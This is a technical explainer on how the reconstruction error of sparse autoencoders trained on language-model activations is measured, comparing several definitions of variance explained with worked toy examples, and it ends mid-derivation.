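# Reconstruction metrics for sparse autoencoders, at initialisation and in small models

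## Sparse autoencoders and the activations they reconstruct

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to reconstruct the internal activations of another network, the host model, while using only a few of its own hidden units on each input. Researchers use SAEs to split a language model's activations, which are hard to interpret number by number, into a larger set of directions that may each represent one recognisable thing. A common measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean.

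### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers that its layers revise in turn. An activation vector is this list for one token at one point in the network, and $d$ is its length.

Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It reports that the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in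 large ones.

Each SAE is trained on activations from one site in one host model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, covers three sites in every layer (attention output, MLP output and residual stream), on hosts from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Even within one host, scores from different sites measure the reconstruction of different sets of vectors.

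The working hypothesis is that the host represents properties of the text, called features, as directions in activation space, and that only a few features are present at any token. If so, a few directions should be enough to reconstruct each vector. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The host can represent many more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them occur together. Single coordinates then respond to mixtures of features. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

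### The forward pass

An SAE has $n$ hidden units, called latents, and $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The computation has these steps:

1. Subtract the decoder bias $b_{dec}$, a learned vector of length $d$, from the activation.
2. Multiply by the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$, which has one row per latent, and add the encoder bias $b_{enc}$. This gives each latent a single number, its pre-activation.
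3. Apply the sparsity rule $\sigma$, which sets most of these numbers to zero. The result $z$ holds the latent activations.
4. Multiply each surviving value by that latent's column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$, its decoder direction. Add up the results and put the decoder bias back.

The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The decoder bias represents what all the activations share, so the latents only have to represent how they differ. Some versions omit the subtraction in the first step. This doesn't change what the SAE can express, because the encoder bias can absorb the subtraction, and McDougall and colleagues fold it into that bias after training.

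The number of latents with non-zero values, averaged over tokens, is the SAE's L0.

### Variance and its directions, in numbers

Suppose a host model's activations have two dimensions and a sample contains four of them: (8, 7), (2, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 5). Real samples contain millions of vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

The mean is the average in each dimension, here (5, 4). Subtracting it leaves the deviations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of a dimension is the average of its squared deviations, which is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 for both dimensions. Total variance is the sum of the variances across dimensions, 10, which is also the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean.

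The two dimensions have equal variance, but two of the points lie far from the centre on the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, while the other two lie close to the centre on the opposite diagonal. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the points vary most, here the first diagonal, with a variance of 9. The second component is the direction perpendicular to PC1, which has the remaining variance of 1. PC1's share of the total variance, $w_1$, is therefore 90%.

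An example SAE for this toy host has four latents, with decoder directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), each of length 1. The encoder uses the same directions, the encoder bias is zero, and the decoder bias equals the mean. The sparsity rule keeps only the largest latent activation on each input.

| Activation | Minus the mean | Active latent | Its value | Reconstruction | Squared error |
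|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | (3, 3) | first | 4.2 | (7.52, 7.36) | 0.36 |
| (2, 1) | (−3, −3) | second | 4.2 | (2.48, 0.64) | 0.36 |
| (6, 3) | (1, −1) | third | 1.4 | (6.12, 3.16) | 0.04 |
| (4, 5) | (−1, 1) | fourth | 1.4 | (3.88, 4.84) | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.80, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.20 per vector.

### The fraction of variance unexplained

An MSE of 0.20 means little until one knows how spread out the activations were. Multiply every activation in the example by ten, and the same SAE, rescaled to match, has an MSE of 20. The problem is a practical one: McDougall and colleagues note that raw activation norms can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The FVU removes the scale by dividing by the spread:

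$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and the sums run over the sample. In the example this is 0.80/40 = 0.02. The variance explained is 1 minus that, or 98%, although papers do not all compute it in the same way.

The denominator is the error of a trivial competitor that ignores its input and always outputs the mean. That gives the scale its fixed points:

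- **FVU of 0:** the reconstruction is exact on every vector.
- **FVU of 1:** the SAE does no better than the constant guess. An SAE with every latent silent and its decoder bias at the mean scores exactly 1.
- **FVU above 1:** the SAE does worse than the constant guess.

The FVU can exceed 1. If all the latents in the example are inactive and the decoder bias is zero, the output is always (0, 0). The squared errors are then 113, 5, 45 and 41, which add up to 204, and the FVU is 5.1.

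Principal component analysis is a second point of comparison. It achieves the lowest reconstruction loss when the encoder and decoder are both linear, as the primer on SAEs in *Position* (2025) notes. With a single component, the best linear scheme for the four points keeps the long diagonal, loses the other one and scores 0.10. The SAE also describes each point with a single number, but it scores 0.02 because different points can use different latents. However, this leaves more directions to interpret.

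### Three sparsity rules

Common SAE designs differ mainly in the rule $\sigma$. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU by itself does not make activations sparse enough, so training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j z_j$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

The L1 penalty depends on the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it makes every active latent too small. For one active latent with a decoder direction of length 1, if $a$ is the value that minimises the squared error, the penalty moves the optimum to $a - \lambda/2$. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights. The usual remedy is to hold the decoder directions at length 1.

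TopK drops the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so the designer fixes L0 directly and training minimises squared error alone. (BatchTopK, a variant, shares out the same budget over a whole batch, so that some tokens get more latents than others.)

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise the number of active latents but not their sizes. Because this number changes in jumps, it gives no ordinary gradient for the thresholds, so training has to approximate one.

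In the toy SAE, the input (8, 7) gives the first latent a pre-activation of 4.2 and the third 0.6, while (6, 3) gives the third 1.4 and the second 0.2. The remaining points mirror these. A plain ReLU would leave two latents active on every input. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the small values and leaves the large ones unchanged, as TopK does with $k = 1$, and gives an FVU of 0.02. A ReLU can reach the same L0 only if the encoder bias falls to −0.6, which also subtracts 0.6 from the large values. The same latents are then active on the same inputs, but the FVU rises to 0.056.

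Results on real language models agree with the toy results. With 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues got lower reconstruction error from TopK than from ReLU at equal sparsity. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK, and often slightly more so.

### Why reconstruction became the standard score

Researchers train SAEs to find the features a language model represents, not to copy activations they already have. No list exists of the features at a given layer, so researchers can't check the latents against one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, say that this is why researchers optimise sparsity and fidelity instead.

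If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, an SAE that has found those directions should be able to rebuild the activations from a few latents, so a large error even at a high L0 suggests that the SAE is missing something. A small error is much weaker evidence that it has found the directions. Bricken and colleagues wanted a single metric to guide their work and tried one based on total information, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used a combination of reconstruction loss, manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, and toy models with known answers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), still treats recovery of a specified structure as a separate endpoint from the reconstruction and sparsity that the training objective rewards.

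### The trade-off between sparsity and error

A trained SAE can reconstruct each vector more accurately with more active latents. The toy SAE has an FVU of 1 with no latents active, 0.02 with one and 0 with two. The FVU of 0 is trivial, since two numbers are always enough to describe a point in two dimensions. Gao and colleagues note more generally that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$.

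"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" fits a formula for the FVU (the MSE divided by the error of always predicting the mean) of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations, as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token $k$, which is the L0. With 131,072 latents and natural logarithms, the formula gives an FVU of roughly 0.42 at $k = 32$, 0.34 at $k = 128$ and 0.27 at $k = 512$. These three SAEs could be equally well trained and differ only in how many latents they can use per token. An FVU therefore can't be interpreted without the L0, since 0.3 might be excellent at an L0 of 20 and poor at an L0 of 500.

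The number of latents also affects the score. At $k = 32$, the same formula gives about 0.30 for an SAE with 16.8 million latents, which is better than the smaller SAE's score with four times as many active latents. If the four toy latents pointed exactly at the four deviations, a single active latent would reconstruct each point perfectly, and the SAE would amount to a lookup table. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$, which would reconstruct perfectly but have no structure worth studying.

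For these reasons researchers usually report a curve of error against L0. They train SAEs of one width at different sparsity settings and compare designs at matching points on the curves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200, and regard the curve as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

Even at matched L0, the SAE with the lower reconstruction error can have the worse dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built synthetic activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of only 5. It reached an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE that they constructed from the true features and held to the same L0 scored 4.88. The trained SAE achieved its lower error by mixing features that tend to occur together into shared latents, so that each active latent covered part of several features. They conclude that most SAEs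 in common use have too low an L0. The evidence from real language models is less direct, because the true features are unknown. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 that their diagnostic selects coincides with the best results at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents.

To interpret an FVU, a reader needs more than the SAE's L0 and number of latents. The reader also needs to know which definition of FVU was used, which tokens it was computed over, what the same SAE would have scored before training, and how far into training it was measured. It also matters whether one direction holds most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 accounts for up to 99.9% of it in some hosts. Other relevant facts are how much worse the host predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and whether the host is so small that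 $k$ is a sizeable fraction of $d$. Finally, the reader needs to know whether the latents correspond to anything the host represents. In one synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but failed to recover the known features.

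## Choosing a definition of variance explained and computing it

The FVU from the previous section is one of at least five ratios that researchers publish under the names "variance explained", "explained variance" and "normalised MSE". These ratios can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same SAE and tokens, so anyone comparing two published scores first has to find out which ratio each one is.

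### Five ratios under one name

Let $e_i = x_i - \hat{x}_i$ be the error on token $i$, $N$ the number of tokens and $\mu$ the mean activation, and let $j$ index the $d$ dimensions. Each formula gives the fraction of variance unexplained, and variance explained is 1 minus that fraction.

| Name | Fraction unexplained |
|---|---|
| Pooled FVU | $\dfrac{\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2}$ |
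| Per-token FVU | $\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_i \dfrac{\lVert e_i \rVert^2}{\lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2}$ |
| Per-dimension FVU | $\dfrac{1}{d}\sum_j \dfrac{\sum_i e_{ij}^2}{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \mu_j)^2}$ |
| Residual-variance FVU | $\dfrac{\sum_j \text{Var}(e_j)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)}$ |
| Uncentred FVU | $\dfrac{\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$ |

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses the pooled FVU from the previous section to score a single dictionary of latents that serves four language models. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses the residual-variance form and proposes an SAE design with fewer dead latents (latents that never activate). *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) also uses the residual-variance form, for SAEs whose latents carry part of their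 activation over to the next token.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) scores public SAEs for five language models with the uncentred form. It calls the result explained variance by convention, but notes that the quantity is actually the fraction of the activations' squared norm that the SAE recovers. The per-token form has spread mostly through software. SAELens, a library for training and evaluating SAEs, and the SAEBench test suite have both used it.

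Most of these definitions give different values on the toy host from the previous section. Its activations are (8, 7), (2, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 5), with mean (5, 4). The table gives the fraction unexplained for four sets of outputs: those of the toy SAE, the same outputs with 1 added to the first coordinate, a constant output at the mean, and a constant output of zero.

| Output | Pooled | Per-token | Per-dimension | Residual-variance | Uncentred |
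|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy SAE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Toy SAE, shifted by (1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Always the mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Always zero | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four columns nearly agree for the unshifted SAE, but they differ more as the output gets worse. A constant output of zero is five times worse than the mean under the pooled definition, but as good as the mean under the residual-variance definition.

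The pooled and per-dimension columns agree here only because both coordinates have the same variance. If two uncorrelated coordinates instead have variances of 100 and 1 and mean squared errors of 5 and 0.5, the pooled FVU is 5.5/101, or 0.054, while the per-dimension FVU is the average of 0.05 and 0.5, or 0.275. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees preserves the lengths of the vectors and errors but gives each new axis a variance of 50.5, and the per-dimension FVU drops to 0.054. Per-dimension FVU therefore depends on the coordinate system. The other four definitions use only lengths and total variances, which rotation does not change.

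### How much each token counts

The pooled and per-token FVU are both averages of the error ratio $r_i = \lVert e_i \rVert^2 / D_i$, where $D_i = \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2$ is a token's squared distance from the mean. The per-token FVU weights every $r_i$ equally, while the pooled FVU weights each one by $D_i$.

Suppose three tokens have squared distances from the mean of 100, 1 and 1, and an SAE makes squared errors of 5, 0.5 and 0.5 on them. The ratios of error to distance are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.35 per token. The pooled FVU is only 6/102, or 0.059, because the distant token has almost all the weight. A second SAE with errors of 10, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.102 pooled and 0.167 per token, so it is worse than the first by the pooled definition but better by the per-token one.

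Reversals like this seem uncommon in practice. The difference between the two definitions was discovered when independently computed pooled scores were inconsistent with those from SAEBench. A comparison over a collection of SAEs, on activations from layers 3 and 4, then found that the two scores were roughly proportional, with a different ratio for each layer.

A short calculation shows why one would expect this. Assume that the size of an SAE's error on a token has nothing to do with the token's distance from the mean. The per-token FVU is then the average squared error times the average of $1/D_i$, while the pooled FVU is the average squared error divided by the average of $D_i$. The SAE's error cancels in the quotient:

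$$\frac{\text{per-token FVU}}{\text{pooled FVU}} \approx \text{mean}(D_i) \times \text{mean}(1/D_i).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every SAE at a site but varies between sites. It is never below 1, and equals 1 only if all tokens are equally far from the mean. In the toy host it is 2.8. The actual quotient is 2.5 for the shifted SAE in the table and 2.4 for the constant zero output. The unshifted toy SAE has a quotient of 1 because its errors grow in proportion to distance from the mean, which violates the assumption.

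SAEs at one site will usually rank in the same order under either definition, as long as all of them are scored with the same one. Comparing layers is riskier, since a per-token score can rise from one layer to the next merely because the distances are more uneven.

Developers disagreed about whether the per-token average is an alternative definition or a bug. The case for calling it a bug is that it isn't a fraction of the variance, and that a few tokens very close to the mean can dominate the average because their denominators are near zero. The milder view is that it measures the typical relative improvement over guessing the mean, even if nobody has found a quantity of independent interest that it equals. The objection about small denominators seems decisive against the *mean* of the ratios but doesn't apply to the median, which is a reasonable measure of how well a typical token is reconstructed.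 Chaudhry and colleagues log the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their scalar metrics beside the mean, a practice worth copying.

### Constant errors and large means

The remaining differences between the pooled, residual-variance and uncentred scores follow from two identities. Let $\bar{e}$ be the mean error vector and $T$ the total variance. Average squared error is the variance of the error plus the squared length of its mean, so

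$$\text{pooled FVU} = \text{residual-variance FVU} + \frac{\lVert \bar{e} \rVert^2}{T}.$$

The residual-variance FVU is therefore the pooled FVU we would get after correcting the SAE's output for its mean error. In the toy example, the shift of (1, 0) has a squared length of 1 and the total variance is 10, so the shift accounts for the full difference of 0.1 between 0.02 and 0.12.

For a fully trained SAE the gap should be small. Training on squared error drives the mean error on the training data, $\bar{e}$, towards zero, because if it were not zero, moving the decoder bias by that amount and adjusting the encoder bias to keep the latents unchanged would lower the squared error. The final scores that Luo and colleagues report are therefore probably close to pooled ones. The gap matters when training has not yet settled the bias, as at step zero, or when the evaluation text differs from the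 training text. It can also remain when the training loss weights tokens unequally, since such a loss brings a weighted mean of the errors to zero, which can leave the plain mean nonzero.

Centring can make a much larger difference. The average squared norm of the activations is their total variance plus the squared length of their mean. Define the offset ratio $\gamma$ as the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations, so that $\gamma^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 / T$. Then

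$$\text{uncentred FVU} = \frac{\text{pooled FVU}}{1 + \gamma^2}.$$

If the squared norm of the mean is 9 and the total variance is 1, then $\gamma$ is 3. An SAE that always outputs the mean leaves a fraction 0.1 unexplained under the uncentred definition and 1 under the pooled one. Reading the uncentred score as variance explained would credit this SAE with 90%, even though its output doesn't depend on its input.

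The formula also converts scores. Suppose a paper gives an uncentred variance explained of 0.8:

| Offset ratio | Pooled variance explained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 |

Cagnetta and Acevedo find uncentred scores above 0.7 at every layer of their five host models, and above 0.8 at most layers. They judge this good enough to use the latents in place of the activations in their experiments. They may well be right, but we can't tell from the scores alone, because the pooled equivalent depends on an offset ratio that varies with the host and the layer. For the same reason, the mean may account for part of any trend in an uncentred score across depth.

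"Normalised MSE" is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues use it for the pooled FVU. *SharedSAE* uses it for the training loss, which divides each token's squared error by that token's squared norm before averaging. Ognev and colleagues switch to the pooled, centred score for evaluation. The per-token division is reasonable in a loss because it stops the activations with the largest norms from dominating training, but a reader who takes the training curve for an FVU will be wrong by an unknown factor.

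### MSE, cosine similarity and relative error

Besides the scale problem described in the previous section, raw MSE depends on how the error is averaged. The usual convention, which Chaudhry and colleagues follow, sums the squared error over the coordinates of each vector and then averages over tokens. Much code instead averages over both coordinates and tokens, which makes the result too small by a factor of $d$, the number of coordinates. A reported MSE of 0.01 might therefore mean a summed squared error of 7.68 per vector in a host with 768 dimensions and 5.12 in a host with 512.

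This slip also affects training, because in an SAE with an L1 penalty, summing over coordinates instead of averaging makes the reconstruction term of the loss $d$ times larger. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ then has to grow by the same factor to keep the balance. Dividing the MSE by the variance inside the loss changes the balance between layers. If the activations double in size, the normalised error stays the same while the penalty doubles, so later layers with larger activations are pushed more strongly towards sparsity. The dictionary_learning library has avoided this by using the unsquared length of the error, which scales in the same way as the penalty.

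Cosine similarity is the dot product of $x$ and $\hat{x}$ divided by the product of their lengths. Luo and colleagues follow the usual practice of averaging it over tokens. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so it does not reflect the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. A reconstruction with the right direction but half the right length has a cosine similarity of 1, although it leaves a quarter of the squared norm unexplained. Chaudhry and colleagues measure shrinkage separately, as the average L1 norm of the reconstructions divided by that of the activations. A ratio of 1 means that the SAE preserves the overall magnitude.

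A large mean also inflates the cosine. In the toy host, where $\gamma$ is about 2, always outputting the mean gives an average cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the mean from both vectors first removes this effect, but the result is not comparable with most published cosines.

The relative error norm is $\lVert e_i \rVert / \lVert x_i \rVert$, usually averaged over tokens. Its square for a single token is that token's uncentred ratio, so a relative error of 10% means the squared error is 1% of the squared norm. Describing an SAE as "within 10%" of its target is therefore ambiguous, because the two readings differ tenfold in squared error. Like the cosine, the relative error norm needs no mean and can be computed on a single token, so it is convenient for monitoring one input at a time.

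Some papers also use a different reference. Luo and colleagues report an $R^2$ whose denominator is the error of an existing SAE. Giving that SAE access to the previous token's latents removed 0.89% of its error on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. If the SAE's FVU were 0.2, this reduction would be about 0.2% of the variance.

### Which definition to use

The pooled FVU is the best default. Its numerator is the quantity that TopK training minimises, always predicting the mean gives a score of exactly 1 at every site, and the score stays the same if all the activations are rescaled or rotated. These properties also make it the most suitable of the five for comparing layers. However, some layers are still harder to reconstruct than others, and a site where a single direction holds most of the variance can still produce a misleadingly good score.

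The pooled score gives too much weight to tokens whose activations are far from the mean. Ognev and colleagues add that pooling under-weights behaviour on rare tokens. Switching to the per-token FVU doesn't fix this, because a word that makes up a thousandth of the text still contributes only a thousandth of the ratios being averaged. It is better to compute the pooled score separately for groups of tokens, such as rare and common ones.

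The other definitions are useful for narrower purposes:

- The residual-variance FVU, next to the pooled one, tells how much of the error a change of bias would remove. On its own it can hide a constant error that the host model would receive if the reconstruction replaced the activation.
- The per-dimension FVU can expose coordinates with little variance that the SAE ignores. It makes sense only if the individual coordinates mean something, and a coordinate that barely varies can dominate it.
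- The uncentred FVU suits cases where the mean is itself part of what the SAE should account for. It needs the offset ratio beside it.

### Choosing the tokens

The evaluation should use tokens the SAE has not trained on. Chaudhry and colleagues monitor training by looping over a held-out portion of the data, then compute the published numbers in a single pass over a separate portion. Using separate portions guards against tuning an SAE to the text used for its final evaluation.

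Sample size and choice of text both affect the measured variance explained. Ognev and colleagues scored their SAEs on the first 20,000 positions of a held-out portion and on the whole portion, and the two scores differed by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. Retraining one of the SAEs from a different random seed moved its score by only 0.1 points. A half-point difference between two papers is therefore meaningless if they used different tokens, though it may be real between two SAEs scored on the same tokens.

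The code must drop padded positions from every sum. A common shortcut is to set both the activation and the reconstruction to zero at those positions instead. This adds nothing to the error but adds $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ to the denominator for every padded position. With an offset ratio of 3 and 10% padding, it halves the FVU. Chaudhry and colleagues avoid padding by packing texts end to end into sequences of fixed length.

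The first token of each text is a special case because many language models give it an activation far longer than any other. Cagnetta and Acevedo describe a few tokens, always including the first, with norms ten to a hundred times larger than those of the rest. If one token in a thousand has 30 times the norm of the others, it accounts for about 47% of the total squared norm.

Their procedure discards the beginning-of-sequence marker, if the host model uses one, and then every token whose squared norm is more than 20 times the layer's median. The second rule removes at most 0.4% of tokens in four host models and 0.9% in Pythia-160M. It changes the score by less than 0.03 in every host model except Qwen3-8B, where the excluded tokens account for essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15.

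Excluding these tokens is defensible if the question is how well the SAE represents ordinary text, but the paper then has to state the exclusion rule next to the score. For a model like Qwen3-8B, it is better to report the score both with and without them, since an SAE that fails on these tokens will also fail on them in use. Luo and colleagues remove the first position from the training data. If the score for an SAE trained this way includes that position, it tests the SAE on activations it had no chance to learn. In the four host models that Ognev and colleagues use, at the layers they chose, no token's activation is more than eight times the median size, so there is no need to decide whether to exclude any.

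### Summing across batches

The activations rarely fit in memory together, so the code has to process them in batches. Five running totals are enough to compute three of the definitions and the offset ratio exactly:

1. the number of tokens, $N$;
2. the sum of the activations, a vector $s_x$;
3. the sum of their squared norms, $q_x$;
4. the sum of the errors, a vector $s_e$;
5. the sum of the squared errors, $q_e$.

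At the end, the total squared distance from the mean is $S = q_x - \lVert s_x \rVert^2 / N$. Then

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{q_e}{S}, \qquad \text{residual-variance} = \frac{q_e - \lVert s_e \rVert^2 / N}{S}, \qquad \text{uncentred} = \frac{q_e}{q_x}, \qquad \gamma^2 = \frac{\lVert s_x \rVert^2 / N}{S}.$$

The subtraction in $S$ loses precision when the mean is large. With an offset ratio of 30, $S$ is about 0.1% of $q_x$, while rounding errors in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can reach about 0.4%. The totals should be in double precision. Alternatively, one pass over the data can find the mean, and a second can sum the squared distances from it.

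Computing an FVU for each batch and averaging the results gives the wrong answer. If the toy activations are split into a distant pair, (8, 7) and (2, 1), and a near pair, (6, 3) and (4, 5), the shifted SAE has an FVU of 0.076 on the first pair and 0.52 on the second. The average is 0.30, but the pooled FVU is 0.12. The smaller the batches, the more the result behaves like a per-token average.

The other shortcut is to use each batch's own mean. If one batch contains (8, 7) and (6, 3) and the other contains (2, 1) and (4, 5), the squared distances from the batch means add up to 20, compared with 40 from the overall mean, so the toy SAE's FVU doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. With batches of $B$ unrelated tokens, this shortcut multiplies the denominator by $(B-1)/B$ on average, a negligible change for batches of thousands.

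However, tokens from the same text are related. Cagnetta and Acevedo find that all the tokens in a sample share a component that remains after subtracting the overall mean and grows with depth. If a batch comes from only a few texts, its mean includes this component, which makes the FVU too high. The error is largest in deep layers, so it could easily be mistaken for a real difference between layers.

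### Original and normalised activations

Many SAEs train on rescaled activations. If the rescaling multiplies every token's activation by the same number, that number cancels in the FVU. When Ognev and colleagues retrained SAEs on raw instead of calibrated inputs as a check, the variance explained changed by at most 0.002.

Rescaling each token by a different factor changes the score. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale every activation to a length of $\sqrt{d}$ before the SAE receives it, so errors on long and short activations count equally. If the SAE makes the same squared error on two normalised activations whose original lengths were 1 and 10, the second squared error is a hundred times the first in the original space. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the normalised activations as having about unit variance per coordinate, but strictly the mean square equals 1, and the variance is smaller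 if the mean is not zero. Even after this normalisation, the MSE per coordinate must therefore be divided by the variance to give an FVU.

Converting reconstructions back to the original space requires the length of each token's activation, which the SAE may not have. Ognev and colleagues faced this problem with SPARC, an earlier shared-dictionary method that works on activations of length 1. Multiplying its reconstructions by each token's true length gave an average variance explained of 0.732, while using one typical length per host gave 0.643. When each host selected its latents alone, the figures were 0.613 and 0.490. The figures based on true lengths are fair only if the application will also store the true length of every activation. Reporting the score in both spaces and saying where the lengths came from resolves the ambiguity.

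Crosscoders are SAEs that reconstruct several layers or several models from the same latents, and each output needs its own FVU. If the outputs were joined into one long vector, the layer or model with the largest activations would dominate the score. Averaging the separate scores is harmless if they are all similar, but the crosscoder in *SharedSAE* has an average variance explained of 0.574, which is not close to the value for any of its four hosts. Three are near 0.69, and Gemma 3 is at 0.233.

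### Checking what a library computes

Source code for these scores is easy to misread. The version of SAELens that used the per-token average summed the squared errors and the squared distances over the coordinates of each vector, divided one sum by the other, and then averaged over tokens. Because the two sums were on separate lines, the code looks at first like it computes a pooled score. Telling the two scores apart requires checking which axis each sum covers and whether the division comes before or after the averaging over tokens.

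The mismatch with SAEBench led to a proposal to correct both libraries or have them report both definitions. A score from either library therefore needs to include the library's version number. EleutherAI's sparsify library divides the summed squared error of a batch by the summed squared distance from that batch's mean. This is a pooled FVU and has the batch-mean problem. The evaluation code in dictionary_learning computes the residual-variance form for each batch and averages over batches.

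Because such code changes, a test is more reliable than a description. The test is to run the function on the four toy activations in a single batch, with zeros as the reconstructions. An unexplained fraction of 12.4 means the function uses the per-token definition. A result of 1 means it uses either the residual-variance or the uncentred definition. Repeating the test with the mean (5, 4) as every reconstruction distinguishes these two, since only the uncentred definition then gives 0.20. A result of 5.1 means the function uses either the pooled or the per-dimension definition. Multiplying the second coordinate of every activation by ten and running the zeros again distinguishes them, since the pooled FVU falls to 4.2 while the per-dimension FVU stays at 5.1.

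## Checking the score before training starts

A few lines of algebra are enough to predict an SAE's FVU before its first update. Comparing that prediction with the FVU measured at step zero tests the evaluation code, the biases and the initial weights together, and takes one pass over the evaluation tokens. The pass has to use the untrained weights, because the first point on a training log may come after some updates, and early updates change the FVU quickly.

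### When the latents add nothing

If every latent is silent, the SAE outputs its decoder bias $b$ on every token. The average squared error is then the total variance $T$ plus the squared distance between $b$ and the mean $\mu$, so

$$\text{pooled FVU} = 1 + \frac{\lVert \mu - b \rVert^2}{T}.$$

With $b = 0$ this is $1 + \gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the offset ratio from the previous section. An offset ratio of 3 gives 10. In the toy host $\gamma^2$ is 4.1, which explains the score of 5.1 for an output of zero. With $b = \mu$ the FVU is 1. The other definitions give different values in the same two cases (the numbers in brackets are for $\gamma = 3$):

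| Output on every token | Pooled | Residual-variance | Uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $1 + \gamma^2$ (10) | 1 | 1 |
| The mean | 1 | 1 | $1/(1 + \gamma^2)$ (0.1) |

The residual-variance FVU therefore can't show whether the bias starts at the mean.

In practice the bias is computed from a sample. The mean of 500 unrelated tokens is at a squared distance of about $T/500$ from the true mean, which raises the FVU to 1.002. Many SAEs start instead from the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance (not squared distance) to the activations. It is less sensitive to a few extreme tokens, but it isn't the mean, so the FVU starts somewhat above 1. The starting FVU can't exceed 2, because the median is at most $\sqrt{T}$ from the mean. This holds because the distance between them is at most the activations' average distance from the median, which is no larger than their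 average distance from the mean, and that is at most $\sqrt{T}$.

### A random dictionary with a ReLU

Latents usually do contribute at step zero. Take an SAE with these properties:

- the decoder columns $w_j$ have length 1 and random directions;
- the encoder is the transpose of the decoder;
- the encoder bias is zero and the decoder bias equals the mean;
- the sparsity rule is a plain ReLU.

Write $y = x - \mu$ for a centred activation and $\hat{y}$ for the part of the output that comes from the latents. Suppose for now that the centred activations spread equally in all directions. The derivation expands the squared error:

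$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 = \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\, y \cdot \hat{y} + \lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2.$$

1. The pre-activation of latent $j$ is $w_j \cdot y$. For a random direction in many dimensions this behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\lVert y \rVert^2 / d$.
2. The ReLU keeps the positive half of the $n$ pre-activations. Their squares add up to about $r \lVert y \rVert^2$, with $r = n/(2d)$.
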